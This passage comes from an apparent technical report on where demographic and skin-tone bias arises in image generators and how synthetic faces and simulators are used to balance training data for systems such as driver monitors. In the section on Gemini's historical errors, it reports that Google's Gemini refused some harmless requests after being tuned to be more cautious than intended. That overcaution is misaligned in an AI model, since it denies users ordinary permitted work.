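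Girrbach and colleagues examined CLIP models that other developers had trained on LAION-400M. For each word, they measured whether its encoding was closer to those of pictures of women or of men. The results correlated with the gender balance of the training pictures at 0.75 to 0.84, depending on which test pictures they used. An encoder can therefore associate "sailor" more with men before the generator starts drawing the picture.

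The encoder and the drawing network together determine whether a request for a skin tone succeeds. *TrueSkin* (Lu, 2025) tested such requests with six tones: dark, brown, tan, medium, light and pale. Each prompt named one tone, and the prompts varied in hair, clothes, lighting, background and camera distance. Each model produced two pictures per prompt, with 50 prompts for each combination of tone and gender, for a total of 200 pictures per tone. Six annotators judged the pictures, and a label needed agreement from at least four.

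| Model | Correct tone | Mean squared error, in steps |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | 61.08% | 0.60 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Large Turbo | 57.50% | 1.00 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 56.08% | 1.12 |

Stable Diffusion XL had trouble with dark skin and often drew light skin too dark, Stable Diffusion 3 mixed up the middle tones, and FLUX did worst on the lighter ones. FLUX's mean squared error was 1.12. It would have been 0.44 if every error had been a single step, so many of its pictures were two or more steps off.

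Some skin-tone errors varied with other words in the prompt. When a prompt mentioned braided hair, FLUX tended to produce darker skin, even when the prompt asked only for pale skin. Snow or night settings had the opposite effect. FLUX produced pale skin in 33 of 40 pictures with these settings, but in only 49 of 200 pale requests overall. The 40 appear to be part of the 200, in which case FLUX produced pale skin in 16 of the other 160.

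Lu attributes this entanglement to the training pictures, where braids tend to appear with deeper skin and pale skin with cold places. The explanation is plausible, but lighting may account for part of the snow result. Lu defines pale skin as skin that "leans cooler" and looks almost colourless in low light, so annotators may more readily label a moonlit face as pale. Either way, when the team with the driver monitor requests pale drivers, the request would succeed mostly in winter scenes, and the monitor could learn to associate pale skin with snow.

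### Guidance multiplies the odds

Classifier-free guidance can magnify whatever the earlier stages have produced. It combines the noise estimates made with the prompt and with an empty one:

guided estimate = empty + w × (prompted − empty)

When the guidance scale w is set to 1, the program uses the prompted estimate unchanged. The usual values are higher, such as 7.5 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 7.0 for Stable Diffusion 3 and 4.0 for FLUX.2.

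Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, give an idealised account of what this does. Each picture's probability is multiplied by the probability of the prompt given that picture, raised to the power w. Treating all pictures of one group alike turns this into a formula for the groups:

p_w(g|c) ∝ p(g) × [p(g|c) / p(g)]^w

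Here p(g) is the share of group g when the prompt is empty, and p(g|c) is its share for prompt c without guidance. Suppose two groups are equally common under the empty prompt, but one is four times as common as the other under prompt c. The bracket is 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6 for the more common group and 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 for the other. At w = 3, these values are cubed to give 4.096 and 0.064, a ratio of 64 to 1.

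| Guidance scale w | Odds | Share of the smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4:1 | 20% |
| 2 | 16:1 | 5.9% |
| 3 | 64:1 | 1.5% |
| 7.5 | 32,768:1 | 0.003% |

The last row shows that the formula can't be taken literally. Bradley and Nakkiran (2024) proved in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* that neither of two standard sampling methods produces the idealised distribution. Real generators drift towards the majority far more slowly than the formula predicts.

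Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured the drift in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* by generating faces for 33 occupations at five guidance scales per model, with three runs of 100 pictures at each scale. In FLUX.2, the gap between the lowest and highest share of women in an occupation averaged 15.9 points. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the rarer gender averaged at least 17 percent at every scale from 2.5 to 12.5, far above the 0.003 percent in the table. Most of the change happens at low scales, so a user who turns guidance down from 12 to 8 should expect little improvement.

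The drift was also lopsided. Kim and colleagues combined 25 of the occupations with four prompt wordings and compared the results with United States workforce figures. Guidance in FLUX.2 strengthened the majority in 96.2 percent of the combinations for male-majority occupations, but in only 39.6 percent of those for female-majority occupations. Kim and colleagues trace this difference to the empty prompt, which leans female.

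The formula shows how that could work. Suppose women make up 61 percent of people under the empty prompt and 55 percent for some occupation. Because 55 percent is below 61, guidance pushes the occupation towards men, even though it starts with a female majority. At w = 3 the share of women falls to 43 percent. The measured turning points were close to the 61 percent in this example. On average, occupations with less than about 61 percent women in Stable Diffusion 3, or 63 percent in FLUX.2, became more male as guidance increased.

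Other sampling settings also affect the imbalance. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) trained a model on faces in which nearly all the young people were women and nearly all the old people were men. Because they knew the exact proportions, they could measure amplification without the caption problem. Strong guidance made the output more stereotyped than the training set, while weak guidance with few denoising steps made it less stereotyped. With Stable Diffusion 2.1 and the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer", increasing the number of steps alone raised the share of men from 94.9 to 98.7 percent.

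Guidance may shift measured skin tone more directly. *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design* (2026) lists oversaturated colour among the side effects of guidance. In the earlier ITA example, if oversaturation raised the yellowness of the class II skin from 15 to 20 without changing its lightness, the angle would fall from 45° to about 37°, which is class III.

### Tuning on human preferences

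Developers often finish a generator by tuning it on human preferences. People pick the better picture from each of many pairs, a program learns to score pictures in a way that predicts their choices, and further training steers the generator towards pictures with high scores. In the usual formulation, the ideal tuned generator produces each picture with probability proportional to its original probability times e^(score/β), where a smaller β allows larger changes.

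This multiplies the odds, as guidance does. If pictures of one group score half a point higher and β is 0.25, the odds in that group's favour grow by a factor of e² ≈ 7.4, and an even split becomes 88 to 12. A preference among raters for smooth skin or bright, warm lighting could be enough to cause this, even without a preference for the group itself, if those features are more common in the group's pictures.

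A score for single pictures also can't reward variety, because it doesn't reflect whether the last 50 lawyers were all men. In the experiment by Roos and colleagues, the score from one preference model levelled off as the number of steps grew, while the share of men kept rising. When Kim and colleagues adjusted guidance in FLUX.2 so that its average distance from an even gender split shrank by 6.7 points, the score from another preference model rose only from 21.15 to 21.18. Overall, these scores barely varied with gender balance. That argues against a strong general push towards one gender, but it also means that tuning on these scores would do nothing to protect a minority.

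Neither experiment tuned a generator on preferences. A direct test would compare one model before and after such tuning, using the same prompts and random starting points. *DefaultShift* makes this kind of comparison for a different late change, the retraining that makes generators faster. Turbo, the accelerated version that shifted skin tones most, also increased gender skew by 0.070, on a scale where zero means no change. For two other accelerated versions, LCM and Lightning, the change was 0.001. Late training can therefore, but does not necessarily, alter who appears in the pictures.

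### The hidden rewrite

Commercial systems that rewrite prompts do so with a separate language model. Users typically can't turn the rewriting off, and they can see the new wording only through the API, if at all.

Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues studied this step in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* with a benchmark called WORLDVIEW. It contains 280 everyday English prompts, such as "a living room", and 31 versions of each that name a place and use a language spoken there, for a total of 8,960 prompts in 15 languages. The team collected the rewritten prompts from DALL-E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT Image 1.5.

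Naming a place changed the meaning of the rewritten prompt compared with the version with no place. The change was smallest for the United States in all three systems, with distances of 0.21 to 0.31, so American settings are closest to the default. For Finland, with prompts in Finnish, the distance reached 0.47. Some distance is desirable, since a living room in Finland should look different from one in Texas.

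The added vocabulary is harder to defend. For Swiss and Nordic places, at least one of the ten most distinctive added words appeared in 77 to 96 percent of the prompts, whatever the topic. "Snow" was added to Finnish prompts about advertising and politics, and pyramids and sphinxes were added to prompts for Egypt.

To test whether rewriting causes stereotyped pictures, the team gave original and rewritten prompts to two open image models that have no rewriting layer, with all other settings unchanged. They used GPT Image 1.5's rewrites for the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India. Rewritten prompts added kangaroos and the outback to pictures of Australia, and cobblestones and pubs to pictures of the United Kingdom. For each model, 13 to 15 such terms became significantly more common in automatic descriptions of the pictures, and only one or two became rarer. India was a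 partial exception, because the models drew bindis and dhotis even from the original prompts, and rewriting added marigolds and the Taj Mahal.

This is the cleanest causal evidence for any stage, because only the prompt changed. It covers one rewriting system and four English-language settings, plus a smaller study of Switzerland, and it concerns cultural stereotypes, not skin tone. But the stereotypes could affect skin tone. If a rewriter adds snow to a request for a driver in Finland, and the image model draws paler skin in snow, as FLUX.1 did, the driver's skin would come out lighter even though the rewriter never mentioned it. This is a conjecture, but a team can check for it by saving the rewritten prompts.

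### How much each stage explains

These studies used different models and outcomes, so their figures can't be added together. The evidence points most strongly to the training data as the source of the imbalance. The data account for nearly all of StyleGAN2's skew, and in Stable Diffusion a linear fit to the gender balance in the data predicts 63 to 64 percent of the variation in gender balance between words. That percentage measures how closely the model's output follows the data from word to word, not how much of the bias the data cause. If a generator doubled every departure from an even split in its training data, the fit would predict 100 percent of the variation, even though half of the skew would come from the model.

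The results from Kim and colleagues imply an upper limit on how much guidance contributes to the imbalance. At the worst guidance scale, FLUX.2's gender split was 44.3 points from even, averaged over occupations. Changing the scale moved the share of women by at most 15.9 points on average, and the range tested included w = 1, where guidance has no effect. At least 28.4 points of the gap were therefore present without guidance, so guidance accounts for at most about 36 percent of the gap at the worst scale.

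Urman and colleagues compared rewritten prompts with descriptions of the resulting pictures. Depending on the system, 33 to 46 percent of the terms that were distinctive of a place in the descriptions were already distinctive in the rewritten prompts. Rewriting did not cause all of that overlap, as the Indian pictures show. Filtering, the text encoder and preference tuning could plausibly contribute to the imbalance too, but there is no comparable figure for them.

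Nearly all of these numbers are for gender or culture. The best figure for race is from Kim and colleagues, who found that changing the guidance scale in Stable Diffusion 3 moved the racial mix by 20.2 points. Lu measured skin tone itself, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause when FLUX draws brown skin for a prompt that asked for pale skin. The cause could be the captions, the encoder or the guidance.

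## Balancing a generator's output by prompts, sampling and fine-tuning

A team can correct a generator's output without knowing which stage skewed it. The team can name the missing groups in its prompts, steer the sampling towards them, or train the generator further on balanced pictures. Prompting works even on commercial systems whose internals the team can't see.

### Naming the groups in the prompt

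The simplest correction splits one prompt into several. To balance 90 pictures of drivers by skin tone, a team asks for 30 with light skin, 30 with medium skin and 30 with dark skin. Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, built a system that makes the user declare the target shares first. A language model then looks for statistics on the people in the request, such as the racial make-up of a country's doctors, and reports its sources and confidence. If it finds nothing reliable, the system aims for equal shares of the six Fitzpatrick skin types, unless the user sets another target. The system then writes a prompt for each group and generates that group's share of the pictures.

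For each of 30 occupations, Nizam and Davis generated 50 headshots from a plain prompt and 50 from prompts that named racial or ethnic groups in equal numbers. When a version of Stable Diffusion was given plain prompts, 69 percent of the people it generated in high-status occupations had type II skin and under 2 percent had type V or VI. In low-status occupations, over 48 percent had type V or VI. The prompts that named groups raised the share of types V and VI in high-status occupations to 30 percent and lowered the share of type II to 27 percent.

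Nizam and Davis also scored how far the pictures were from equal thirds of light, medium and dark skin:

error = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the observed share of band i and qᵢ is its target share. The score is 0 for a perfect match and 0.67 if everyone falls in one band. The average score fell from 0.129 to 0.030. The scores don't entirely match the published shares, which imply a score of about 0.23 for the uncorrected high-status pictures instead of the reported 0.179. The shares are probably more reliable.

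Two earlier methods made the balance worse. With one, EntiGen, 77.9 percent of people in high-status occupations and 92.9 percent in low-status ones had dark skin. Nizam and Davis suggest that captions seldom mention light skin because it is the default, so asking for dark skin has a strong effect while asking for light skin has almost none.

They measured skin tone by ITA without separating it from lighting, so light skin in a dim picture could count as dark. They also did not check whether naming a group changed the clothing, setting or expression. A team that used this method for drivers would have to check for both problems itself.

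### Counting the pictures

Equal numbers of prompts for each group give equal numbers of pictures only if the generator follows every prompt equally well. Suppose prompts for dark skin succeed 60 percent of the time and otherwise produce light skin, while prompts for light skin always succeed. Fifty prompts of each kind then give 30 dark-skinned people and 70 light-skinned ones. Getting 50 of each takes about 83 prompts for dark skin and 17 for light skin.

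*DebiasPI* (Bonna, Huang and colleagues, 2025) automates this kind of adjustment for OpenAI's DALL-E 3. The user sets the number of pictures wanted from each group. After each picture, the program subtracts one from the number for the group shown, and when a group's number reaches zero, it tells the generator to stop choosing that group. To identify the group in each picture, the program can use either the generator's own record of what it drew or a separate classifier. Relying on the generator's record is risky because, in the example above, it might list 50 dark-skinned people when there were only 30.

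Uncorrected, DALL-E 3 drew men for 197 of 200 headlines about career success. When Bonna and colleagues asked for equal numbers of men and women without keeping count, 56 percent of the pictures showed men. With counting, 50 pictures spread over nine racial groups included five or six from each group. A request for 45 women and five men produced exactly those numbers, which a separate classifier confirmed.

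Skin tone was harder to control. Balancing the nine racial groups produced only medium-brown skin. Even when the target was heavily weighted towards light skin, DALL-E 3 produced none of the four palest shades on the Monk scale. This test had only 50 pictures, and the program averaged the colour of the face without correcting for lighting, which may explain some of the missing shades. But if a generator can't produce a skin tone, a program that counts the results will keep prompting for that tone without getting it.

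### Gemini's historical errors

A diversity correction can produce inaccurate images when a provider applies it to requests that already determine who should appear, as happened with Google's Gemini chatbot in February 2024. Users who asked for German soldiers of 1943 got pictures of Black and Asian people in uniform, and some pictures of the founders of the United States showed people who weren't white. Google paused Gemini's generation of images of people on 22 February.

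The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice-president at Google, explained the errors on the company's blog. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, but had failed to account for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Google began restoring images of people in late August 2024, starting with paying subscribers.

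Declaring the target lets users see and change the correction, but the target may still not be sensible. If the language model in Nizam and Davis's system found no statistics for a historical scene, the system would default to equal shares, which could produce the same kind of error. Historical accuracy matters little to a team generating images of present-day drivers, but a hidden correction could still upset the team's totals, because the provider would be adjusting prompts the team had already balanced.

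### Searching the generator evenly

With access to the generator, a team can search for rare faces directly. When StyleGAN2's input numbers are random, only 9.4 percent of the faces it generates have dark skin. Chang and colleagues used a method called quality-diversity sampling to search for input numbers that would produce underrepresented faces.

They set up four scales: feminine to masculine, light to dark skin, short to long hair, and twenties to fifties. The text-and-image model CLIP placed each face on every scale. Together the scales form a grid, and the program tries to fill each cell with the best face it can find. It starts with one list of numbers and works out which small changes would improve the picture and which would move it along each scale. It then tries random mixtures of these changes:

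new list = old list + |c₀| × (change for quality) + Σ cⱼ × (change along scale j)

The numbers c₀ and cⱼ set the size of each change. The program keeps a new face if its cell is empty or it improves on the face already there. In later attempts, the program favours the mixtures that improved the collection most.

In the resulting 50,000 faces, the share with dark skin rose to 25.2 percent, and the share classified as old rose from 37.0 to 45.7 percent. But head position, which was not one of the scales, became less varied. The share of faces in profile fell from 12.6 to 5.8 percent, which would be a serious loss for a monitor that has to recognise a driver looking away. Including "well-lit" in the wording used to judge quality produced lighter skin as well as brighter images.

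Chang and colleagues then pretrained a face-recognition model on the faces before training it on photographs that included few dark-skinned people. Without synthetic faces, the model's accuracy on dark-skinned people was 88.08 percent. Random StyleGAN2 faces raised it to 88.69 percent and the balanced set raised it to 88.94 percent, so most of the gain came from adding faces rather than balancing them. Training on a larger, racially balanced collection of photographs gave 96.22 percent without any synthetic faces.

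### Fine-tuning on balanced pictures

Fine-tuning changes a generator's defaults, so users don't have to name demographic groups in their prompts. In an early example from the video company Runway, *Mitigating stereotypical biases in text to image generative systems*, Esposito, Atighehchian and colleagues (2023) combined 57 ethnicities and 170 professions with different ages, genders and settings to create roughly 89,000 prompts. They generated a picture for each with Stable Diffusion XL and used the pictures to fine-tune that model and the older Stable Diffusion 1.5.

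They also fine-tuned version 1.5 on smaller sets with different mixes of skin tone. The table shows the people each model drew when the prompts mentioned neither ethnicity nor gender:

| Pictures used for fine-tuning | Light | Medium | Dark |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 2% | 18% |
| 11,900 with light skin | 82% | 12% | 6% |
| 11,900 with medium skin | 66% | 32% | 1% |
| 11,900 with dark skin | 13% | 6% | 81% |
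| 35,600 with all three | 39% | 26% | 34% |

The default output clearly followed the fine-tuning data, but the exact shares are doubtful because the same program sorted the training pictures and labelled the results, and its skin tone labels matched human labels only 63.4 percent of the time. Its gender labels matched 99.9 percent of the time, but gender was harder to balance. After fine-tuning on all 89,000 pictures, with ethnicity and gender left out of the captions, the share of women in version 1.5's output rose from 31 percent to 61 percent, although the training set was split about equally between men and women.

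### Prompted faces for detecting pain

People with severe dementia often can't say that they are in pain, so researchers are developing programs that detect it from the face. Most public datasets for this purpose show younger adults. *SynPain* (Taati, Muzammil and colleagues, 2025) used the commercial generator Ideogram 2.0 to create 5,355 pairs of pictures. Each pair shows the same synthetic person twice, once with a neutral face and once either in pain or with another expression, such as laughing. The people belong to five racial or ethnic groups and are aged either 20 to 35 or 75 to 93. The dataset, including 40 short videos, cost less than $800 to generate.

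Taati and colleagues first used it to test existing software. FaceReader, a commercial program that measures facial movements, failed to find a face in 11.4 percent of pictures of Black people, compared with 1.0 percent of pictures of White people. It failed on 29.9 percent of pictures of Black people in pain.

They also tested a pain detector built for older adults. Its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random picture of pain above a random picture without pain, was 0.729 for young faces and 0.663 for old ones. The detector may be worse on older people, or Ideogram may draw their pain less convincingly. Two people who checked the pictures recognised the intended expression in 96 and 94 percent of them, but those figures combine all groups, so they can't rule out that the expressions were less convincing on older faces.

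Taati and colleagues added the 2,895 older pairs to a training set of 225,834 real images and tested the detector on videos of 95 real older adults. Average precision, which is high when the detector finds pain with few false alarms, rose from 0.345 to 0.369, a statistically significant gain. AUROC rose only from 0.775 to 0.778, which was not significant. Among people with dementia, AUROC fell from 0.787 to 0.778, although average precision rose.

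### Equal counts, unequal variety

SynPain has nearly equal numbers of synthetic people from each demographic group, but some groups contain many near-duplicates. Taati and colleagues compared the faces with a recognition program that scores similarity up to a maximum of 1. Two pictures of the same synthetic person typically scored 0.72, and pictures of different people typically scored 0.19. Among supposedly different East Asian women, 5.7 percent of pairings scored above 0.8, compared with 0.3 percent among White men. On average, each of the 531 East Asian women had about 30 near-duplicates, while each White man had one or two.

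The prompts partly explain the differences in variety, since they used only nine nationalities for East Asian people but 43 for White people. However, images of women were more alike than images of men in all five groups, which suggests that the generator also contributed.

Low variety may also have weakened training. A detector trained only on the East Asian pictures scored 0.572 on East Asian faces, where 0.5 is chance. One trained on about the same number of South Asian pictures scored 0.772 on South Asian faces.

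The Vendi score measures variety as an effective number of different faces. It is calculated from a table of the similarities between all pairs of pictures:

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

The λᵢ are the table's eigenvalues, scaled to add up to 1. Suppose 100 pictures show five people 20 times each, and similarity is 1 for the same person and 0 for different people. Then five of the eigenvalues are 1/5 and the rest are 0, so the score is 5. If the pictures show 100 different people, the score is 100. Counting only labels would give the same total, 100 pictures, for both sets.

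Yeung, Teramoto and colleagues (2024), in *VariFace*, used this score at Sony to steer a face generator towards greater variety. They also balanced race and gender, and controlled how far each picture departed from the person's average face. To see what each measure contributed, they left it out, generated 500,000 pictures and trained a face-recognition model on them. The table gives its accuracy on real photographs from a test with four racial groups:

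| Training pictures | African | Asian | All four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| VariFace | 88.95% | 87.33% | 89.78% |
| Without race and gender control | 86.50% | 83.65% | 88.20% |
| Without Vendi guidance | 87.83% | 87.80% | 89.35% |
| Without control of variation within each person | 87.57% | 86.52% | 88.79% |
| Real photographs | 88.22% | 86.97% | 89.86% |

Balancing the labels helped most, but variety between people and within each person's pictures also raised overall accuracy. The generator was trained on the same real photographs as the model in the last row. With 6 million synthetic pictures, accuracy reached 93.66 percent.

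### SynthFaces

For a newer dataset described in *SynthFaces*, Karpukhin, Bobkov and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to produce identity codes, lists of numbers that a recognition program uses to tell faces apart. The user chooses the age, race and gender for each code before any face is generated. Arc2Face, an existing generator, turns the code into a face, and generators based on Flux place that person in different scenes. The dataset has 150,000 pictures, about ten for each person.

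Karpukhin and colleagues measured imbalance by KL divergence, which is zero when all groups have equal shares. It averaged 0.048 over age, race and gender, compared with 0.449 for the FFHQ photographs. They also tried prompting Flux.2 for each group in turn. This cut the imbalance from 0.891 to 0.101, but the faces became more alike, with the average distance between each face and its nearest neighbour falling from 0.257 to 0.201.

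The pipeline is limited by the generators it uses. Karpukhin and colleagues warn that Arc2Face may produce less accurate or less varied faces for groups that are rare in its training data. Their filtering results give some support for this. When they removed flawed and repetitive faces, the imbalance in age rose from 0.0001 to 0.121 because these faces were more common in some groups than in others.

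They then trained a face-recognition model on 500,000 pictures from the first two stages of the pipeline. To measure fairness, they set the model to wrongly match 0.1 percent of pairs showing different people and counted how often it missed a true match. They divided the miss rate of the worst-served racial group by the overall miss rate, so a ratio of 1 means equal treatment. The table compares the results with two other synthetic datasets, averaged over five standard tests:

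| Training set | Miss ratio of the worst-served group | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SynthFaces | 1.097 | 76.4% |
| HyperFace | 1.280 | 88.4% |
| Vec2Face | 1.531 | 93.5% |

The SynthFaces ratio is 28 percent lower than Vec2Face's, not 40 percent as Karpukhin and colleagues state. More importantly, a lower ratio doesn't mean fewer errors for the worst-served group. A system that misses 60 percent of true matches overall with a ratio of 1.1 misses 66 percent for that group, while one that misses 10 percent with a ratio of 1.5 misses only 15 percent. Low accuracy can also make the ratio look better, since the ratio can't exceed 1.67 when the overall miss rate is 60 percent.

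Karpukhin and colleagues partly attribute the low accuracy to an early stage of training. Balance alone is unlikely to explain it, because VariFace reached 94.05 percent on the same five tests with 500,000 pictures.

### When generated pictures train the next generator

Generated pictures can end up in the training data of later models, as about 13 percent of the pictures in MONET did. If each generator draws a group a little less often than its training data show it, the loss can build up. A simple model illustrates this:

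next share = f × s + (1 − f) × (1 − d) × current share

Here f is the fraction of the training pictures that are fresh photographs, s is the group's share of those photographs, and d is the fraction of its share that the group loses each time a generator reproduces its data. Suppose s and d are both 10 percent:

| Fresh photographs | Group's eventual share |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| 10% | 5.3% |
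| 50% | 9.1% |
| 87%, as in MONET | 9.8% |

Without fresh photographs, the share falls to 3.5 percent after ten rounds. If d is zero, it stays at 10 percent no matter how many pictures are synthetic. This is consistent with the theory in *Data Feedback Loops* (2022), in which bias is more stable when a model closely reproduces its training distribution and when more of the data come from people. Variety could still decline even if the share is stable. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that repeated training on a model's own output can remove the rare extremes of the data.

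Experiments on whether generated images amplify bias in later models have given mixed results. *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?* (2024) tested this by adding generated images to the training data of models that match images with text or write captions. Bias by gender, ethnicity, age and skin tone did not consistently increase. One suggested reason is that the generated images had much the same biases as the original data. Another is that their faces were too blurred or distorted for the models to learn demographic features from them. If so, this protection would disappear as generators improved.

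When a generator is fine-tuned repeatedly on its own pictures, its demographic mix can shift because of changes in seemingly unrelated features, such as colour. In an experiment from *Multi-modal Synthetic Data Training and Model Collapse* (2025), ten rounds of fine-tuning made the colours more saturated and changed the gender balance of occupations, with more women in the published example. When the researchers reduced the saturation after each round, the gender balance of most occupations moved back towards its starting point, so checking only gender would have missed the cause.

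The demographic mix of generated images can drift even without retraining. *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) examines a loop in which one model describes a picture and another draws a new picture from the description. In a small test that began with text, the people in the pictures were mostly young, female and light-skinned. That test ran only five rounds per emotion, too few for firm conclusions, but larger tests that began with photographs drifted in similar directions.

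Ordinary quality checks may not catch widening demographic gaps in time. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) found that, in the language models it studied, repeated training on synthetic text widened these gaps before the usual quality measures fell sharply. It is uncertain whether image generators behave the same way, but a team that reuses generated pictures can guard against the problem by keeping a fixed set of real photographs in the training data and recounting the demographic groups after every round.

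## How a simulator builds a person and lights the scene

Prompts, sampling and fine-tuning can only produce people the generator can draw. A parametric simulator assembles each person from separate parts, such as a head shape, an expression, a skin and a hairstyle, and then adds light. In *Fake it till you make it*, Wood, Baltrušaitis and colleagues (2021) describe a face simulator built at Microsoft, which they used to train face-analysis models on rendered pictures alone. Later work at Microsoft extended the simulator.

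### A face as a list of points

The simulator starts from a template, which is an average face with a neutral expression. The template is a mesh of 7,667 points joined into 7,414 flat polygons. The program changes the face by moving the points:

face = T + βS + ψE

T is the template's list of points, each with three coordinates. β is a list of numbers that sets the person's identity, and S records how far and in which direction each of those numbers moves every point. ψ and E do the same for expression.

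In a simplified example with one identity number, β, and one expression number, ψ, the tip of the chin starts at (0, −60, 40) millimetres in the template. If a unit of identity moves the chin by (0, −2, 1) and β is 1.5, the offset is (0, −3, 1.5). If a unit of "mouth open" moves it by (0, −30, −10) and ψ is 0.5, the offset is (0, −15, −5). Adding both offsets puts the chin at (0, −78, 36.5). The program does this for all 7,667 points, then turns the head, neck and eyes around four joints. Points on the throat follow a weighted average of the head's and neck's movements, so the skin bends smoothly.

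Wood and colleagues learned S from 3D scans of 511 people with neutral faces. They removed noise and hair from the scans by hand and fitted the template to each one, so that each template point marked the same feature, such as the corner of the mouth, on every face. A program then found the S and the 511 lists of β that best reproduced the scans. To create a new face, the simulator draws a β from a multivariate normal distribution, a bell curve in many dimensions, fitted to those 511 lists.

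The numbers in β summarise whatever differences the scans contained, so random faces roughly follow the mix of people in the scan collection. Because no single number stands for age, gender or ancestry, a user can't simply set this part of the simulator to "woman, 75".

An artist made E by hand. Most of the values of ψ come from a library of 27,000 expressions, which the team built by fitting a 3D face to photographs with marked facial points. These points are too sparse to capture some expressions, such as puffed cheeks, so the team added an animated sequence of extreme expressions. The program also picks a random gaze direction and adjusts the eyelids to match, which is useful for a driver monitor.

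### Skin, hair and clothes

The face's skin comes from one of 200 texture sets, also taken from scans. Each set has an albedo map and two maps of the skin's relief, one for shapes too small for the mesh and one for pores. The program derives the pore map from the albedo by treating small dark spots as slight dips. This works for pores, but it would also turn a freckle into a shallow pit. The skin material also lets some light enter, scatter and leave at another point.

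Wood and colleagues reused whole scanned skins because models that generate new textures reproduce wrinkles and pores poorly. Skin tone in their simulator therefore comes from one of 200 scanned skins, and no setting adjusts pigment continuously from light to dark.

Artists made the hair strand by strand, and a full head has more than 100,000 strands. The library has 512 hairstyles, 162 pairs of eyebrows, 142 beards and 42 sets of eyelashes, which can be combined in about 495 million ways. Separate settings control pigment and greyness. The wardrobe has 30 outfits for the upper body, 36 items of headwear, 11 of eyewear and seven face coverings.

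### Light recorded in real places

The lighting comes from 448 panoramas of real places. These have a high dynamic range, so they preserve the difference in brightness between a lamp and a white wall, which an ordinary photograph records as the same white once both exceed the camera's range. The program wraps a panorama around the head in a sphere and treats every part of it as a light source. A ray tracer then follows paths of light between the camera, the face and the panorama. The panorama also serves as the background, so the light on the face matches the scene behind it.

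The program can render the same face with the same skin in all 448 panoramas. With 200 skins, that makes 89,600 possible pairs of skin and panorama. If the program chose both uniformly at random, a set of 100,000 pictures would still miss about a third of the pairs, so a team that needs a particular pair should request it explicitly.

Researchers can also project recorded light onto real people. For *Pixel Cube*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2026) built a room two metres across and lined it with 90 LED panels that display a panorama on all sides. Twelve cameras film the person inside at 60 frames a second while the panels switch rapidly between environments, capturing the same movement under several kinds of light. In each cycle, the panels also display plain white to produce a flatly lit picture that records albedo.

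The skin in these videos is real, but the panels limit the light. Their peak luminance is 1,900 candelas per square metre, so even with every panel fully white, a face would receive at most about 6,000 lux (π × 1,900), far below Euro NCAP's daytime limit of 100,000 lux. A longer exposure can compensate for low overall brightness, but no small patch of panel can imitate the hard shadows of direct sun. The videos are also limited by the number of people who can come to the room. Zhang and colleagues added digital people from MetaHuman, a character tool for the game engine Unreal, to get more variety in skin tone, face shape and hair.

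Wood and colleagues suggest that a simulator could render faces for a new infrared camera that monitors drivers at night, before many prototypes exist. But the panoramas and skin textures they describe record visible colour, so a realistic infrared picture would also need measurements of how skin and lamps behave in infrared.

### Why the labels are exact

Someone labelling a photograph has to judge where the corner of an eye is. A simulator already has the corner's position in three dimensions, because it is a known point on the mesh, and it calculates where that point falls in the picture:

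horizontal position = focal length × sideways distance / distance from the camera

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a point 30 millimetres to the right and 600 millimetres away appears 1,000 × 30 / 600 = 50 pixels right of centre. The same information gives the depth of every visible surface, the direction it faces and whether it belongs to the skin, hair or an eye. Dim light and dark skin don't affect these labels, because the program doesn't have to find the eye in the finished picture. Wood and colleagues also trained a model to locate 679 facial points, about ten times the usual number and too many for people to mark consistently.

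The simulator's exact labels can still disagree with human ones. When a head turns, annotators tend to mark the jaw along the visible outline of the face, whereas the simulator's jaw points stay fixed to the mesh. For a fair comparison, Wood and colleagues trained a small second network to convert the main model's predictions into human-style labels. This network received only predicted and human labels, never the photographs. The main model therefore learned entirely from synthetic pictures, but the reported scores also depend on human labels of real photographs.

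### Results on real photographs

Wood and colleagues trained a model to find 68 facial points and tested it on 300W, a standard collection of photographs. They measured the average error as a percentage of the distance between the outer corners of the eyes. For comparison, they trained the same kind of model on 300W's own training photographs. The table gives the errors on the set's 554 common and 135 challenging pictures, where lower is better:

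| Training | Common | Challenging |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, full method | 3.09 | 4.86 |
| Synthetic, no clothing | 3.20 | 5.09 |
| Synthetic, no hair or clothing | 3.36 | 5.37 |
| Synthetic, changes to appearance only | 3.93 | 6.80 |
| Synthetic, no augmentation | 4.25 | 7.87 |
| Synthetic, no label conversion | 5.61 | 8.43 |
| Real, full method | 3.37 | 5.77 |
| Real, no label conversion | 3.44 | 5.71 |

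Augmentation means altering the training pictures at random, for example by rotating, warping, blurring or brightening them. Wood and colleagues say it matters especially for rendered pictures because these lack a camera's imperfections. Changes to appearance, such as colour and contrast, cut the common error by 0.32 points, and adding rotations and warps cut it by another 0.84, so much of the benefit may have come from greater variety in how the faces were positioned in the frame.

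Hair and clothing had a smaller effect. Training on bald, unclothed synthetic heads gave about the same error on the common test pictures as training on real photographs. It did worse on a further 600 pictures, where the average error was above 10 percent in 13, compared with seven for training on real photographs and three for the full synthetic method.

The real photographs had an advantage because they came from the same collection as the test, while the synthetic set was probably much larger. The size of the training set may matter a good deal. A separate task was to label each pixel as skin, nose, hair and so on. On Helen, which has 2,000 training photographs, synthetic training scored 92.0 and real training scored 91.6. On LaPa, which has 18,176, synthetic training scored 90.1 and real training scored 90.9. The best specialised method on 300W's common pictures had an error of 2.72,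 so synthetic training was competitive but not the best.

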